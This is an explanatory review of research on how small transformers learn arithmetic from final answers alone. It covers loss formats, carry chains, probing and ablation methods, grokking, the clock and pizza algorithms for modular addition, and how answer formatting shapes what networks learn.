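# What small transformers learn when trained on arithmetic from final answers alone

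## What final-answer supervision is, and how a small transformer is taught arithmetic

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's language models. Researchers also train much smaller ones on only arithmetic, starting from random weights, to find out what procedure they learn from questions and answers without being shown a method. A training example might be 347+231=578. The network gets only the answer, 578, and a number that measures how far off its prediction was, whereas a child learning column addition is taught where to start and how to carry.

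### From digits to a prediction

Software first splits the line into tokens, the units a transformer takes as input and produces as output. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) uses this same sum as its running example. With one token per digit, the question becomes eight tokens (3, 4, 7, +, 2, 3, 1, =) and the answer three (5, 7, 8). A learned table, the embedding, then maps each token to a vector, which is a list of 256 numbers in that paper's models. Most designs also add information about position, because attention alone captures order poorly and the order of the digits distinguishes 347 from 743.

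From here on, each position has its own vector, and every layer reads that vector and adds something to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel between layers, because it does no processing itself. Whatever one layer writes there stays unless a later layer removes it.

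A layer has two parts. The first is attention, which consists of several heads working side by side. At position i, a head assigns a weight a(i,j) to every position j up to and including i. The weights add up to 1 and depend on how well the two positions' vectors match, under matrices that the network learns. The head then adds this to the stream at position i:

Σ a(i,j) · x(j) · W

Here x(j) is the vector at position j and W is another learned matrix. Quirke and Barez point out in *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) that heads are the only part of a transformer that moves information from one position to another. So to predict the first digit of the answer, the heads have to move the 3 and the 2 of the hundreds column to the position of the "=" sign, along with enough information about the columns to their right to determine whether there is a carry.

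The second part, the feed-forward layer, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a learned matrix, applies a simple non-linear function g, and multiplies by a second matrix, which gives g(xW₁)W₂. A network could use this layer to turn "a 3, a 2 and no carry" into "5". After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at "=" into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the equations in full. The most probable token, 5 if training has gone well, is added to the input. The network then runs again to produce the 7, and again for the 8.

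Quirke and Barez's model has one layer with three heads. At the larger end, *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (Lee, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2024) starts from a model with six layers and about 10.6 million weights.

### The loss, with and without steps

Training lowers a quantity called the loss. For one target token, the cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct token. Under final-answer supervision the total runs over the tokens of the answer and nothing else:

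L = −log p(5 | 347+231=) − log p(7 | 347+231=5) − log p(8 | 347+231=57)

The question is part of the input, but the loss includes only the answer digits. Suppose the network gives the correct digits probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9. With natural logarithms, the three terms of the loss are about 0.11, 1.61 and 0.11, so most of the correction concerns the tens digit. An optimiser then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the total. Baeumel and colleagues repeated this 200,000 times, with 256 sums at each step. During training the network always continues from the correct earlier digits, whereas in a test it continues from the digits it has written itself.

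Some experiments use ordinary next-token prediction instead, which includes the question's tokens in the loss. Predicting randomly drawn operands teaches the network nothing about how to add, so it is reasonable to count these experiments as final-answer supervision too. Including the question does matter when an experiment compares two kinds of target. *MathShikkha* (2026), which compares answer-only and step-by-step training on word problems in Bangla, leaves the prompt out of the loss in both conditions so that only the target differs.

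Step supervision means that training also supplies targets for intermediate results. The usual way to do this is a scratchpad, a format that *Show Your Work* (2021) introduced, in which the steps appear as text before the answer. In the shorter of the two scratchpad formats that Lee and colleagues tested, the target for our sum looks roughly like this, with A for the digit written down and C for the carry:

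A->8, C->0; A->7, C->0; A->5, C->0. 578

Each of these tokens, including each carry, now has its own term in the loss. The task is much easier to learn in this format. On three-digit addition, Lee and colleagues reached 100% accuracy with 2,000 examples, but they never reached it with the plain format.

Steps can also enter the training without ever appearing in the output. *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (2026) describes a network that learns to follow a chain of nodes through a graph. During training only, a small linear predictor has to recover each intermediate node from the network's hidden states, and the loss becomes

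L = L(answer) + λ · (1/k) · Σ L(step i)

for k steps, with λ set to 1. After training the predictor goes in the bin, and the network prints a bare answer. Someone who saw only its inputs and outputs would take it for a product of final-answer supervision, which it isn't. The distinction lies in what the loss graded. (A hybrid known as implicit chain of thought starts with written steps and removes them gradually, and will matter for four-digit multiplication.)

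One practical reason to withhold written steps, even though they make learning much easier, is that they put the computation in the output. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained small transformers to multiply four-digit numbers. With written steps, the models reached 100% accuracy within 13,000 training steps, but then "there is nothing left to find inside the network." When a model is trained on answers alone, any procedure it uses has to be inside the network.

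Training on final answers alone can give the network different amounts of help, depending on how the answer is written. The loss above has three terms, so a wrong tens digit produces a signal about the tens digit. Baeumel and colleagues compare this with a network that must emit 578 as a single token out of a thousand. A blind guess succeeds one time in a thousand either way, since (1/10)³ = 1/1000, but the single token brings one loss for the whole number and no credit for getting two digits out of three. Writing the lowest digit first breaks the problem down further, because each digit then needs only its own column and the carry from the digit before. All of these formats count as final-answer supervision, but results from one do not necessarily carry over to another.

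### Many procedures with the same loss

The loss depends only on the probabilities the network outputs. A network could produce 578 from a lookup table with an entry for every question. It could apply digit rules and carries, column by column. Or it could compute the total s as a single quantity and use a formula to get each digit. The tens digit, for example, is ⌊s/10⌋ mod 10. If each procedure puts nearly all the probability on the right digits of every training example, their losses are nearly equal, and training doesn't directly favor any of them.

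Counting the possible questions can sometimes rule out a lookup table. There are a million sums of two numbers below 1,000, which a network with ten million weights might store. There are ten billion sums of two five-digit numbers (leading zeros allowed), and Quirke and Barez trained on 1.8 million of them. Their model still had a low loss on questions it had not seen in training, so it must have been computing something. Counting does not show which of the other candidates a model has learned, or whether its carry rules are complete.

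To see how an incomplete set could survive training, it helps to be exact about carries. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, splits the school method into two tasks: add the digits in each column, and carry a one where necessary. A carry is the 1 that passes to the next column on the left when a column's digits, plus any carry coming in, total 10 or more. What a column does with carries depends on its two digits alone. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, sort columns accordingly:

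| The two digits sum to | Effect | Example | Share of the 100 digit pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or less | Stops a carry: none goes out, even if one comes in | 4+3 | 45 |
| 9 | Passes a carry on: one goes out only if one comes in | 5+4 | 10 |
| 10 or more | Creates a carry: one always goes out | 6+7 | 45 |

The rightmost column has nothing coming in, so a 9 there produces no carry.

In 347+231 the columns sum to 5, 7 and 8, so nothing carries, and a network that only added each column modulo 10 would get the sum right. This is true of about one in six three-digit sums with random digits (0.55³). In 555+445=1000, the units create a carry, the tens and hundreds both pass it on, and the leading 1 of the answer depends on the units column, the one furthest from it. Such a run of columns is called a carry chain. A chain of this form, from the units to a new leading digit, occurs in 0.45 × 0.1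 × 0.1 of three-digit sums, or about one in 220, and in about one in 22,000 five-digit sums.

A procedure that checks for carries only two columns down gets every three-digit sum right except that one in 220, so the fault barely raises the average loss over random training data. With longer numbers it fails on more sums, because a chain can occur in more places, but full-length chains become very rare. Quirke and colleagues therefore add extra chains to their training data, so that failing on them raises the average loss more, without showing the model any intermediate steps.

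The same ambiguity exists outside arithmetic. In the sequence task of *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025), two lengths always match in the training data. A shortcut that relies on position can therefore reach 100% training accuracy, but it fails when the lengths differ.

### Looking inside the network

The loss doesn't show how the network reaches its answers, so researchers examine the trained network itself. They use the term "circuit" for a subset of the network's parts, and the connections between them, that carries out a particular computation. They mainly use three tools.

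A linear probe is a linear model that researchers fit to a network's internal vectors to test whether some quantity can be read from them. Baeumel and colleagues fitted probes to the vectors at the "=" sign in models that write the lowest digit first. The probes could recover the units digit, which is the 8 in our sum, but in the models with one token per digit throughout they found the tens digit only 11% of the time at the last layer, when chance is 10%. That suggests these models work out one digit at a time. Baeumel and colleagues caution that the information could still be there in a form that a linear probe can't decode. Ferrando and colleagues stress that a successful probe shows a correlation and does not show that the network uses the information. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of image models that count objects, states both warnings in its title.

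Ablation tests whether a network uses a particular part by removing or blanking that part and checking whether the network's behaviour suffers. Quirke and Barez replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its average. On questions that need only digit addition, removing the first or second head raised the loss from 0.05 to 0.08. Removing the third raised it to 3.7, so they concluded that the third head supplies the digit sums. Researchers can also replace the output with zeros, but Ferrando and colleagues warn that this may push the network into states it never normally enters. Other parts can also compensate for the missing one, which makes it look less important than it was.

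Activation patching is more specific. Researchers run the network on two inputs, copy an internal state from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes to match. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, class this as a form of ablation and call it interchange ablation. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), a study of pretrained language models, has an example with our sum. The base run is 347+231=578 and the source run is 347+415=762, where 7+5 creates a carry. The researchers copy the activity of the neurons that handle the units digit from the source run into the base run. The output should become 572 if those neurons hold only the digit, or 582 if they also hold the carry.

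The result of a patch depends heavily on the source. Satariyan and colleagues wanted to swap a carry in multiplication without changing anything else, so for each problem they picked a source whose column sum was as close as possible to the original, usually identical. In one test, the output digit then followed the carry in 85–95% of cases. When they instead patched in an average over unmatched sources, it did so in about 10%, the rate expected from guessing a digit. They also discount any patch at the last layer, because the state copied there is the answer itself.

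### Two kinds of test

The other source of evidence is how the network behaves on new inputs, which can be new in two senses. In a random held-out test, researchers set aside some problems at random and train on the rest. Lee and colleagues test this way, using pairs of operands absent from the training set. The usual score is exact match, the share of problems on which every digit is right. A high score shows that the network has done more than store its examples. It is weak evidence about rare cases, because a random sample of 500 three-digit sums will contain only about two of the full-length carry chains described above.

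*Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (Shintani, 2026) shows that a random test of addition can be easy to pass. Column addition has only 200 rules, two for each pair of digits (with and without an incoming carry). Shintani's baseline has no neural network and simply records the rules used in the training problems and recombines them. It scored 1.000 on a random 80/20 split of all two-digit sums, but 0.000 when the held-out problems were the ones with sustained carries.

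That second split is an out-of-distribution test, meaning that its inputs differ from the training data in a known way. The difference can be the carry pattern, as here, or length, as in *Show Your Work*, where models trained on numbers of up to eight digits were tested on sums with nine and ten. Models without a scratchpad failed those longer sums completely. A model can do well on held-out examples that resemble its training data and still fail an out-of-distribution test. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025), two-layer transformers were almost perfect on held-out random graphs and close to zero on graphs made of two separate chains or two separate clusters. Changing only the layout can also make a model fail. One of Shintani's models had an exact match of 92% on two-digit sums written as 49+07=056, but 0.08% when the same sums were written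 as 049+007=0056.

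## Modular addition: a learned algorithm made of rotations

The learned procedure that researchers understand best is for modular addition, a simpler task than 347+231. Modular addition works like addition on a clock face. To compute a+b mod p, you add the two numbers and subtract p if the total is p or more. With p=113, 70+60=130 becomes 17.

This task has no digits and no carries. Each number from 0 to 112 is one token, and so is the answer, so the loss for 70 + 60 is the single term −log p(17 | 70+60=). The tokens are arbitrary labels, so the input doesn't show that 70 is next to 71. There are only 12,769 possible questions, which makes the task like filling in the empty cells of a 113 × 113 table. A test can cover every cell left out of training, so it will catch even rare failures, whereas a sample of five-digit sums can miss errors on long carry chains.

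### Grokking

The task became popular because of an odd delay in learning that Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported in *Grokking*. They trained a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 weights to complete tables for a dozen operations, computing the loss only on the answer. In their best-known run, they used half of the table for division modulo 97 as training data. The network got almost every training example right in under 1,000 steps. On the other half, it barely improved on chance until step 100,000, and it needed close to a million steps to get nearly all of it right. They called this delay grokking. Someone who stopped the run at step 50,000 would have concluded that the network had only memorized its examples.

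The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. For a table of permutations of five objects, with 25–30% of the cells in the training set, removing one percentage point of the data raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step, more than halved the number of examples needed compared with most other changes that Power and colleagues tried. The network never generalised on some tables, including x³+xy²+y mod 97, where it failed even with 95% of the cells.

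One paper plotted the output weights of a network trained on modular addition and found the numbers arranged around a circle. It did not explain how the network used the circle.

### Turning numbers into angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. The model had four attention heads and 512 neurons (the entries of the vector inside the feed-forward layer). They trained it on a random 30% of the input pairs, about 3,830, with strong weight decay. The network soon fitted the training pairs, and its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 passes through the data.

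The learned procedure starts by turning each number into an angle. Let k be a whole number, the frequency, and let w = 2πk/113. The embedding represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a clock hand that has turned through the angle wa. As a runs from 0 to 113, the hand makes k full turns, so 113 lands where 0 does. The wrap-around in modular addition therefore needs no separate step.

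To add the numbers, the network has to add the angles. It can do so with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Each term is a product of something computed from a and something computed from b. Attention can compute these products because it multiplies one token's vector by a weight that can depend on another token. The feed-forward layer can approximate them with its non-linear function.

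The network then has to give a score to every candidate answer c. A third identity turns the hand back by the angle wc:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

For a given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers, so this is just a weighted sum and the output matrices can compute it. The result is 1 when c equals a+b mod 113 and less than 1 for every other candidate. The last step adds up the results for several frequencies:

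score(c) = Σ α(k) · cos(w(k) · (a+b−c))

where w(k) is 2πk/113 and α(k) is the weight that the network gives to frequency k.

In principle one frequency is enough, since the right answer always has the highest score. The trouble is how narrowly it wins. With k=1, the right answer to 70+60 scores 1 and its neighbour 18 scores cos(2π/113), or about 0.998. A higher frequency only moves the problem elsewhere. With k=14 the neighbour drops to 0.71, but eight steps on the number line take the hand through almost exactly one full turn (8 × 14 = 112), so now 25 scores 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues took apart used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they all have equal weight, the scores are:

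| Candidate c | k=1 alone | k=14 alone | k=35 alone | All five key frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 18 | 0.998 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 0.90 | 0.998 | −0.99 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 2.59 |

The highest-scoring wrong candidates are 33 and 1, which are equally far from the right answer on opposite sides. The right answer leads them by 2.41 with these five frequencies, compared with 0.0015 with one. Softmax turns differences between scores into ratios of probabilities. To make the right answer about 22,000 times as probable as either of them, the network would have to multiply the scores by about 6,500 with one frequency, but only by about 4 with five. Large multipliers need large weights, which weight decay discourages.

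### Evidence from the weights and from ablation

Nanda and colleagues checked each stage of this. The embedding has noticeable strength at only six frequencies, and the later parts of the network use five of them. In the feed-forward layer, they found ten directions, two for each of those five frequencies. Activity along each direction follows cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)), which explains 93–98% of the variance. The formula for the score, with five fitted weights, explains 95% of the variance in the network's 1.4 million scores (113³, one for each input pair and candidate answer).

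The ablations are more convincing. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably. Removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%, so the rest of what the network computes slightly harms its predictions. Removing the ten directions in the feed-forward layer raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 (ln 113) from guessing uniformly among the 113 answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) replicated the results for 113 elements.

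A single frequency accounts for at least 85% of the variance in 433 of the 512 neurons, but less than 85% in the other 79.

### What happens during the delay

After identifying the key frequencies, Nanda and colleagues measured how much the network relied on them at each saved stage of training. One of their measures, the excluded loss, is the loss on the training pairs after removing the key frequencies from the scores. Another, the restricted loss, is the loss with only those frequencies kept.

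For the first 1,400 passes the excluded loss fell along with the ordinary training loss, so the network was fitting its examples without the rotations. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400 the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall. The network was starting to rely on the rotations even for examples it already got right, while its loss on held-out pairs hardly changed. Then, until about pass 14,000, the weights shrank sharply and the held-out loss fell steeply. The rotations were therefore in place well before accuracy jumped, and the jump came as weight decay removed the remaining memorised answers. Both measures can be calculated only with the frequencies of the finished network, so Nanda and colleagues could not use them to predict when a new run would grok.

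Other early explanations also involve the size of the weights. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) plotted loss against the overall size of the weights. The training curve is L-shaped, with low loss for any weights above a certain size, and the held-out curve is U-shaped, with low loss only in a middle range. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit its training data at once, but its weights can take a long time to shrink into the range where it generalises. Using this explanation, they produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic tables. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one, with weight decay favouring whichever produces the same scores with smaller weights.

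Weight decay can't be the whole explanation. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without some form of regularisation, but Power and colleagues switched weight decay off for their million-step run on division, and the network still generalised. Noise in training may have had a similar effect there, since they found that adding noise also helps networks generalise.

### The pizza, and attempts at a single account

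The intermediate multiplication step is the weakest part of the rotation account. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59 and found that some of them do not use this step. The researchers called the rotation algorithm the "clock" and the alternative the "pizza".

A pizza network also places the numbers on circles, but then it simply averages the two points. On an ordinary clock face, take all the pairs that add up to 4. The midpoint of 1 and 3 lies towards 2 o'clock. The midpoint of 6 and 10 (16, which is 4 on the clock) lies towards 8 o'clock, on the same line through the centre but on the opposite side. Each answer has its own line, so the network only has to find which pair of opposite slices the midpoint falls in. In symbols, the midpoint is

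cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

Absolute values remove the difference between opposite sides, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and 2t is the full angle w(a+b). A feed-forward layer computes absolute values easily: |x| is max(x,0) + max(−x,0). The score for c comes out as

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

This is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart a and b are, and the factor makes the method fail when a and b are opposite each other on the circle. On a clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the midpoint can't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. Zhong and colleagues tested for this failure in a network whose attention they had fixed to be uniform. When they kept only one of its circles, it got 32.8% of all sums right and failed at particular values of a−b. With three circles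 it reached 91.4%, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. On each isolated circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores and the clock formula about 75%. A network with ordinary attention got 100% with three circles and did not fail at particular values of a−b.

Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention between these two designs and found a fairly sharp switch from pizza to clock. Wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Both algorithms fit the training data perfectly, so here the architecture determines which one a network learns. Many networks learned neither. Of the one-layer transformers that reached 100% on held-out sums, only 34% had embeddings that met the paper's strict test for circles, and most of the others were left unexplained.

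McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks and pizzas are versions of one strategy. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets you identify, for example, a whole number from 0 to 90 from its remainders on division by 7 and 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number is 10. A frequency works like an approximate remainder. In the table above, k=14 gives nearly the same score to 17, 25 and 33, so it roughly narrows the answer to a set of numbers spaced 8 apart. Each further frequency rules out most of the remaining candidates.

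This also explains why a handful of frequencies is enough. McCracken and colleagues prove that if a network picks m frequencies at random, then with probability at least ρ the right answer leads every rival by more than δm, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where n is the modulus. For n=113, an even chance and δ=0.1, the right-hand side is about 3.9, so four frequencies will do. The requirement grows only with the logarithm of n, and the number of frequencies that they counted in trained networks grew at that rate too. One kind of network is an exception. With a single hidden layer and no learned embedding, it uses every available frequency, and they don't know why.

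This general description can cover both algorithms partly because it doesn't specify how the network combines a and b. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined that step in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They trained 703 networks of each of four designs on addition modulo 59 and looked at the inputs to the first layer of neurons. In the networks with learned attention, the supposed clocks, these inputs formed the same flat disc of midpoints as in pizza networks. The same was true of a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues conclude that the clock's intermediate step "does not occur naturally in practice".

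That may go too far, since the two kinds of network in Zhong and colleagues' experiments behaved differently when a and b were opposite each other. All of these papers report that the numbers sit on circles at a few frequencies and that the score peaks where cos(w(a+b−c)) does. They differ on how the network gets from the circles to that score.

### How training picks the frequencies

Nothing in the task favours frequency 14 over 15. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why some frequencies are learned and not others in a simpler network, which has two layers and no attention and is trained modulo 23. After training, each neuron's input weights follow a cosine wave with one frequency and a phase φ (a shift along the wave). Its output weights follow a wave of the same frequency with phase ψ, which is always twice φ.

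Before training, a neuron's random weights are a mixture of all 11 possible frequencies. He and colleagues prove that when the initial weights are small, the frequencies in a neuron grow independently of one another. Each grows at a rate proportional to cos(2φ−ψ), while its phases drift towards ψ=2φ. The frequency that starts out strongest and best aligned therefore outgrows the others exponentially and comes to dominate the neuron. They call this a lottery, and it would explain why networks trained on the same table end up with different frequencies.

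A single neuron gives a poor answer because its output also contains unwanted waves. With many neurons per frequency and evenly spread phases, most of these waves cancel out, leaving a peak at a+b and two false peaks half as high, at 2a and 2b. He et al. also replaced the non-linear function in a trained network. With |x| or x², the network still got every sum right. With x or x³, its accuracy fell to about 4%, which is chance for 23 possible answers. This makes sense if the network relies on the symmetric part of the function, as the pizza algorithm does when it uses absolute values.

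*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that this analysis writes the weights as waves from the start, and so assumes a link between waves and modular addition that it ought to explain. The paper instead tries to derive the waves from the statistics of the training data. Along with chance and the data, the architecture and the learning rule affect how much a network concentrates on a few frequencies. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), five frequencies held 98.5% of the strength of a transformer's embedding but only about 75% in networks without attention. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) found that a modified learning rule made a network spread its reliance over more frequencies.

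Rotations also work for multiplication. Every non-zero number modulo 113 is a power of 3, and multiplying powers of 3 means adding their exponents modulo 112. Power and colleagues had pointed out that addition and multiplication are therefore the same task to a network that sees only arbitrary labels. Yet researchers who later studied multiplication networks found a dense mixture of frequencies and suspected a different algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes that impression to their choice of tool. If you list the numbers in order of their exponents instead of their size, a few clean frequencies appear.

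### Combining addition with looking things up

A network trained only on a table of sums uses its circuit only for addition. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on addition problems modulo 59 in which letters could stand for numbers. For example, the answer to c=1, b=17, a=42, b+19 is 36. Each sum contained zero, one or two variables, and the training target was only the final answer.

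The training data excluded about 30% of the number pairs in every form, so if 1+3 was left out, c+3 after c=1 was too. It also excluded certain letters from certain positions in the sum. In two out-of-distribution tests, the trained network scored 99.4% on problems with withheld pairs and 99.6% on problems with letters in new positions.

The lookup uses both layers. In the first, the position holding 17 attends to the letter just before it and picks up the label b, while the "=" position attends to the two terms it has to add, b and 19. In the second, the "=" position attends to whichever number carries the label b. The feed-forward layer then receives almost the same vector as it would for 17+19, and adds the numbers with the usual waves. To confirm this, Exoo and colleagues bypassed the lookup and fed pairs of numbers directly into the addition part, which got 99.94% of all pairs right.

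The network learned addition within the first 5,000 steps and the lookup between steps 5,300 and 5,400, when accuracy on problems with variables rose sharply. It still made errors when the letter b was in a position where it had never appeared during training, until around step 15,000. A second run showed similar jumps at different times and had trouble with a different letter.

The mix of problems probably helped a great deal, because it included plain sums, which gave the addition circuit its own training signal without any step supervision. The training data also had to include at least a quarter of the number pairs, and at least one two-variable problem for every five plain sums.

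### Pretrained language models

Language models that learned arithmetic from ordinary text also use waves. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied sums of numbers below 100 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They found that the models represent a number by its position on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, together with a straight line for its size, and they call this shape a helix. Patching the fitted helix into GPT-J in place of the true internal state restored most of the right answer's score (7.2, compared with 8.3 for the true state and 3.1 for a polynomial fit). They conclude that the models build the helix for a+b from those for a and b, much as the clock does. An earlier paper by Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), describes a "bag of heuristics", in which about 200 neurons per layer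 each respond to a simple pattern and slightly raise the scores of matching answers. For example, one neuron in Llama3-8B responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. The two findings are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest, since a neuron that responds to every tenth value of a+b is both a simple heuristic and part of a wave. But neither paper found anything as compact as five frequencies and one formula, and all of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

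## How the format of the answer decides what is learned, and in what order

The networks trained on modular addition had to give each answer as a single token. In ordinary addition, an answer such as 578 can be written as one token or as one token per digit, starting from either end. The format changes what each term of the loss rewards, which affects which procedure a network learns, how much training it needs and which digits it gets right first.

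### One token or three

Baeumel and colleagues varied the format of the question and the format of the answer separately. Their networks added two numbers with a sum of at most 999. Each operand was either one token or three, one per digit, and so was the answer, which gives four combinations. Numbers split into digits were written with the lowest digit first, so 347+231=578 became 743+132=875. Every network had 4 layers, vectors of 256 numbers and about 3.4 million weights, and the loss covered only the answer.

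They trained 720 networks in all, with different learning rates, weight decays and random starting weights. For each combination they then picked the five saved networks that did best on 500 held-out problems. The average exact match was:

| | Answer as three digits | Answer as one token |
|---|---|---|
| Operands as three digits | 1.000 | 0.989 |
| Operands as one token | 0.986 | 0.853 |

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the format of the answer drives the differences between networks. These accuracies alone don't show that, because splitting only the operands into digits raises accuracy from 0.853 with single tokens throughout to 0.989, and splitting only the answer raises it about as much, to 0.986. The training curves are better evidence, because the accuracies come from the five best networks, which hides how often training goes badly. The two kinds of network with digit answers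 had similar curves, and so did the two kinds with one-token answers. Training converged quickly from every starting point with digits throughout, but often did not with single tokens throughout.

When every number is a single token, the task is close to modular addition, with 1,000 arbitrary labels and no wrap-around. Only about 500,000 different problems are possible, and a full training run draws 51 million, so the network sees almost every problem outside the held-out set dozens of times. It still missed about 15% of the held-out problems. It got the hundreds digit right in 96% of cases, the tens digit in 92% and the units digit in only 86%, so many of its wrong answers were about the right size.

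The answer format also affected which digits of the answer the probes could recover at the "=" sign. When both the operands and the answer were split into digits, the probes could recover only the units digit, which the network outputs first. The same was largely true when only the answer was split. When the answer was a single token, all three digits could be recovered by the last layer, though the units digit was hard to recover linearly if the operands were also single tokens.

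Baeumel and colleagues had predicted this pattern from their minimal computation hypothesis, which holds that a network computes what its current output token requires and is "under no direct pressure to resolve more". A network that outputs 578 as a single token must determine all three digits at that step, but one that outputs 8, then 7, then 5 can compute the 7 and the 5 later.

### Why starting with the lowest digit can help

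Putting off the later digits costs nothing when the lowest digit comes first, because carries travel in the same direction as the writing. Let a and b be the two digits in a column, c the carry coming in (0 or 1) and d the digit written in the answer. Lee and colleagues write the school method as two formulas:

d = (a + b + c) mod 10

carry out = ⌊(a + b + c) / 10⌋

The second formula seems to require c, which depends on the column before, which depends on the one before that. But the written digit already includes the effect of c, and there are only two cases:

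- If the column total is below 10, then d = a + b + c, which is at least a + b.
- If the total is 10 or more, then d = a + b + c − 10. Since c is at most 1, d is at most a + b − 9, which is less than a + b.

The carry out of a column is therefore 1 exactly when the digit just written is smaller than the sum of the two operand digits. In 128+367=495, the units digits add to 15 and the written digit is 5, so there is a carry. The tens digits add to 8 and the written digit is 9, so there is no carry.

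This rule also works for columns that sum to 9, where the operand digits alone don't determine the carry. If the written digit is 9, no carry came in and none goes out, but if it is 0, a carry came in and one goes on to the next column.

A network that writes the lowest digit first never has to trace a carry chain back to its source. For each new digit it needs at most five others: the two in the current column, the two in the previous column and the digit it has just written. This is true even of 9999+1, where each 0 in the reversed answer, 00001, shows that there is a carry into the next column.

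Starting with the highest digit rules out this shortcut. Lee and colleagues prove that the first digit then depends on every digit of both operands. For example, if 999 is added to a three-digit string of zeros with at most one 1, the sum is at least 1000 if there is a 1 in any column, and 999 otherwise. A network that ignores any column will therefore get some leading digits wrong. It has to account for the lower columns before it writes their digits, which the carry circuits in the next section do.

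### When the task needs more than the loss rewards

Baeumel and colleagues repeated their experiment with numbers in the usual order, a harder test of the minimal computation hypothesis because the model must look ahead. The loss at the "=" sign still rewards only the hundreds digit, but getting that digit right now requires knowing whether a carry arrives from the tens. When what the gradient rewards differs from what the task requires, the researchers expect some information about later digits to appear early.

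It did. The table gives the accuracy of linear probes at the last layer, for networks that write their answers digit by digit:

| Answer digit probed at "=" | Operands | Lowest digit first | Highest digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Three digits | 11% | 29% |
| Second | One token | 12% | 69% |
| Third | Three digits | 10% | 13% |
| Third | One token | 18% | 56% |

A probe can beat chance here even if the network hasn't computed the digit. If you know only whether the tens column produced a carry, the best guess for its written digit is 0 if it did and 9 if it didn't. With random digits, these guesses are right about 19% of the time, so a score of 29% could mean that the network computes the carry and little else. Scores of 69% and 56% are too high for that explanation. The networks with one-token operands seem to compute much more than the hundreds digit needs, which fits the hypothesis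 less well.

Baeumel and colleagues point out a risk in this gap between what training rewards and what the task requires. The network can learn look-ahead only as a by-product of getting the current digit right, and the loss does not require it to learn look-ahead completely. They suggest that tasks with a large gap may produce brittle solutions, but leave this to future work.

### Plain, reversed and scratchpad formats in 2023

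In the first version of their paper, from July 2023, Lee and colleagues compared plain and reversed answers for adding two numbers of up to three digits. With plain answers, accuracy levelled off at just over 85%, even with 10,000 training examples. With reversed answers, the network could not add when trained on 1,000 examples but added almost perfectly when trained on 4,000. As the numbers grew to five, seven and ten digits, the plain format needed more and more examples, while the reversed format needed about the same number.

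Written steps further reduced the number of examples needed. Networks trained with a detailed scratchpad, which spells out each column's addition, reached 100% accuracy with 1,000 examples. But each scratchpad example takes 281 tokens and a reversed sum takes only 15, so the reversed format needed the fewest training tokens overall. Lee and colleagues also replaced the digits and carries in a shorter scratchpad with random ones while keeping the final answers correct. This slowed learning, but with enough examples the networks still reached full accuracy, so they must have been able to compute the answer without correct written steps.

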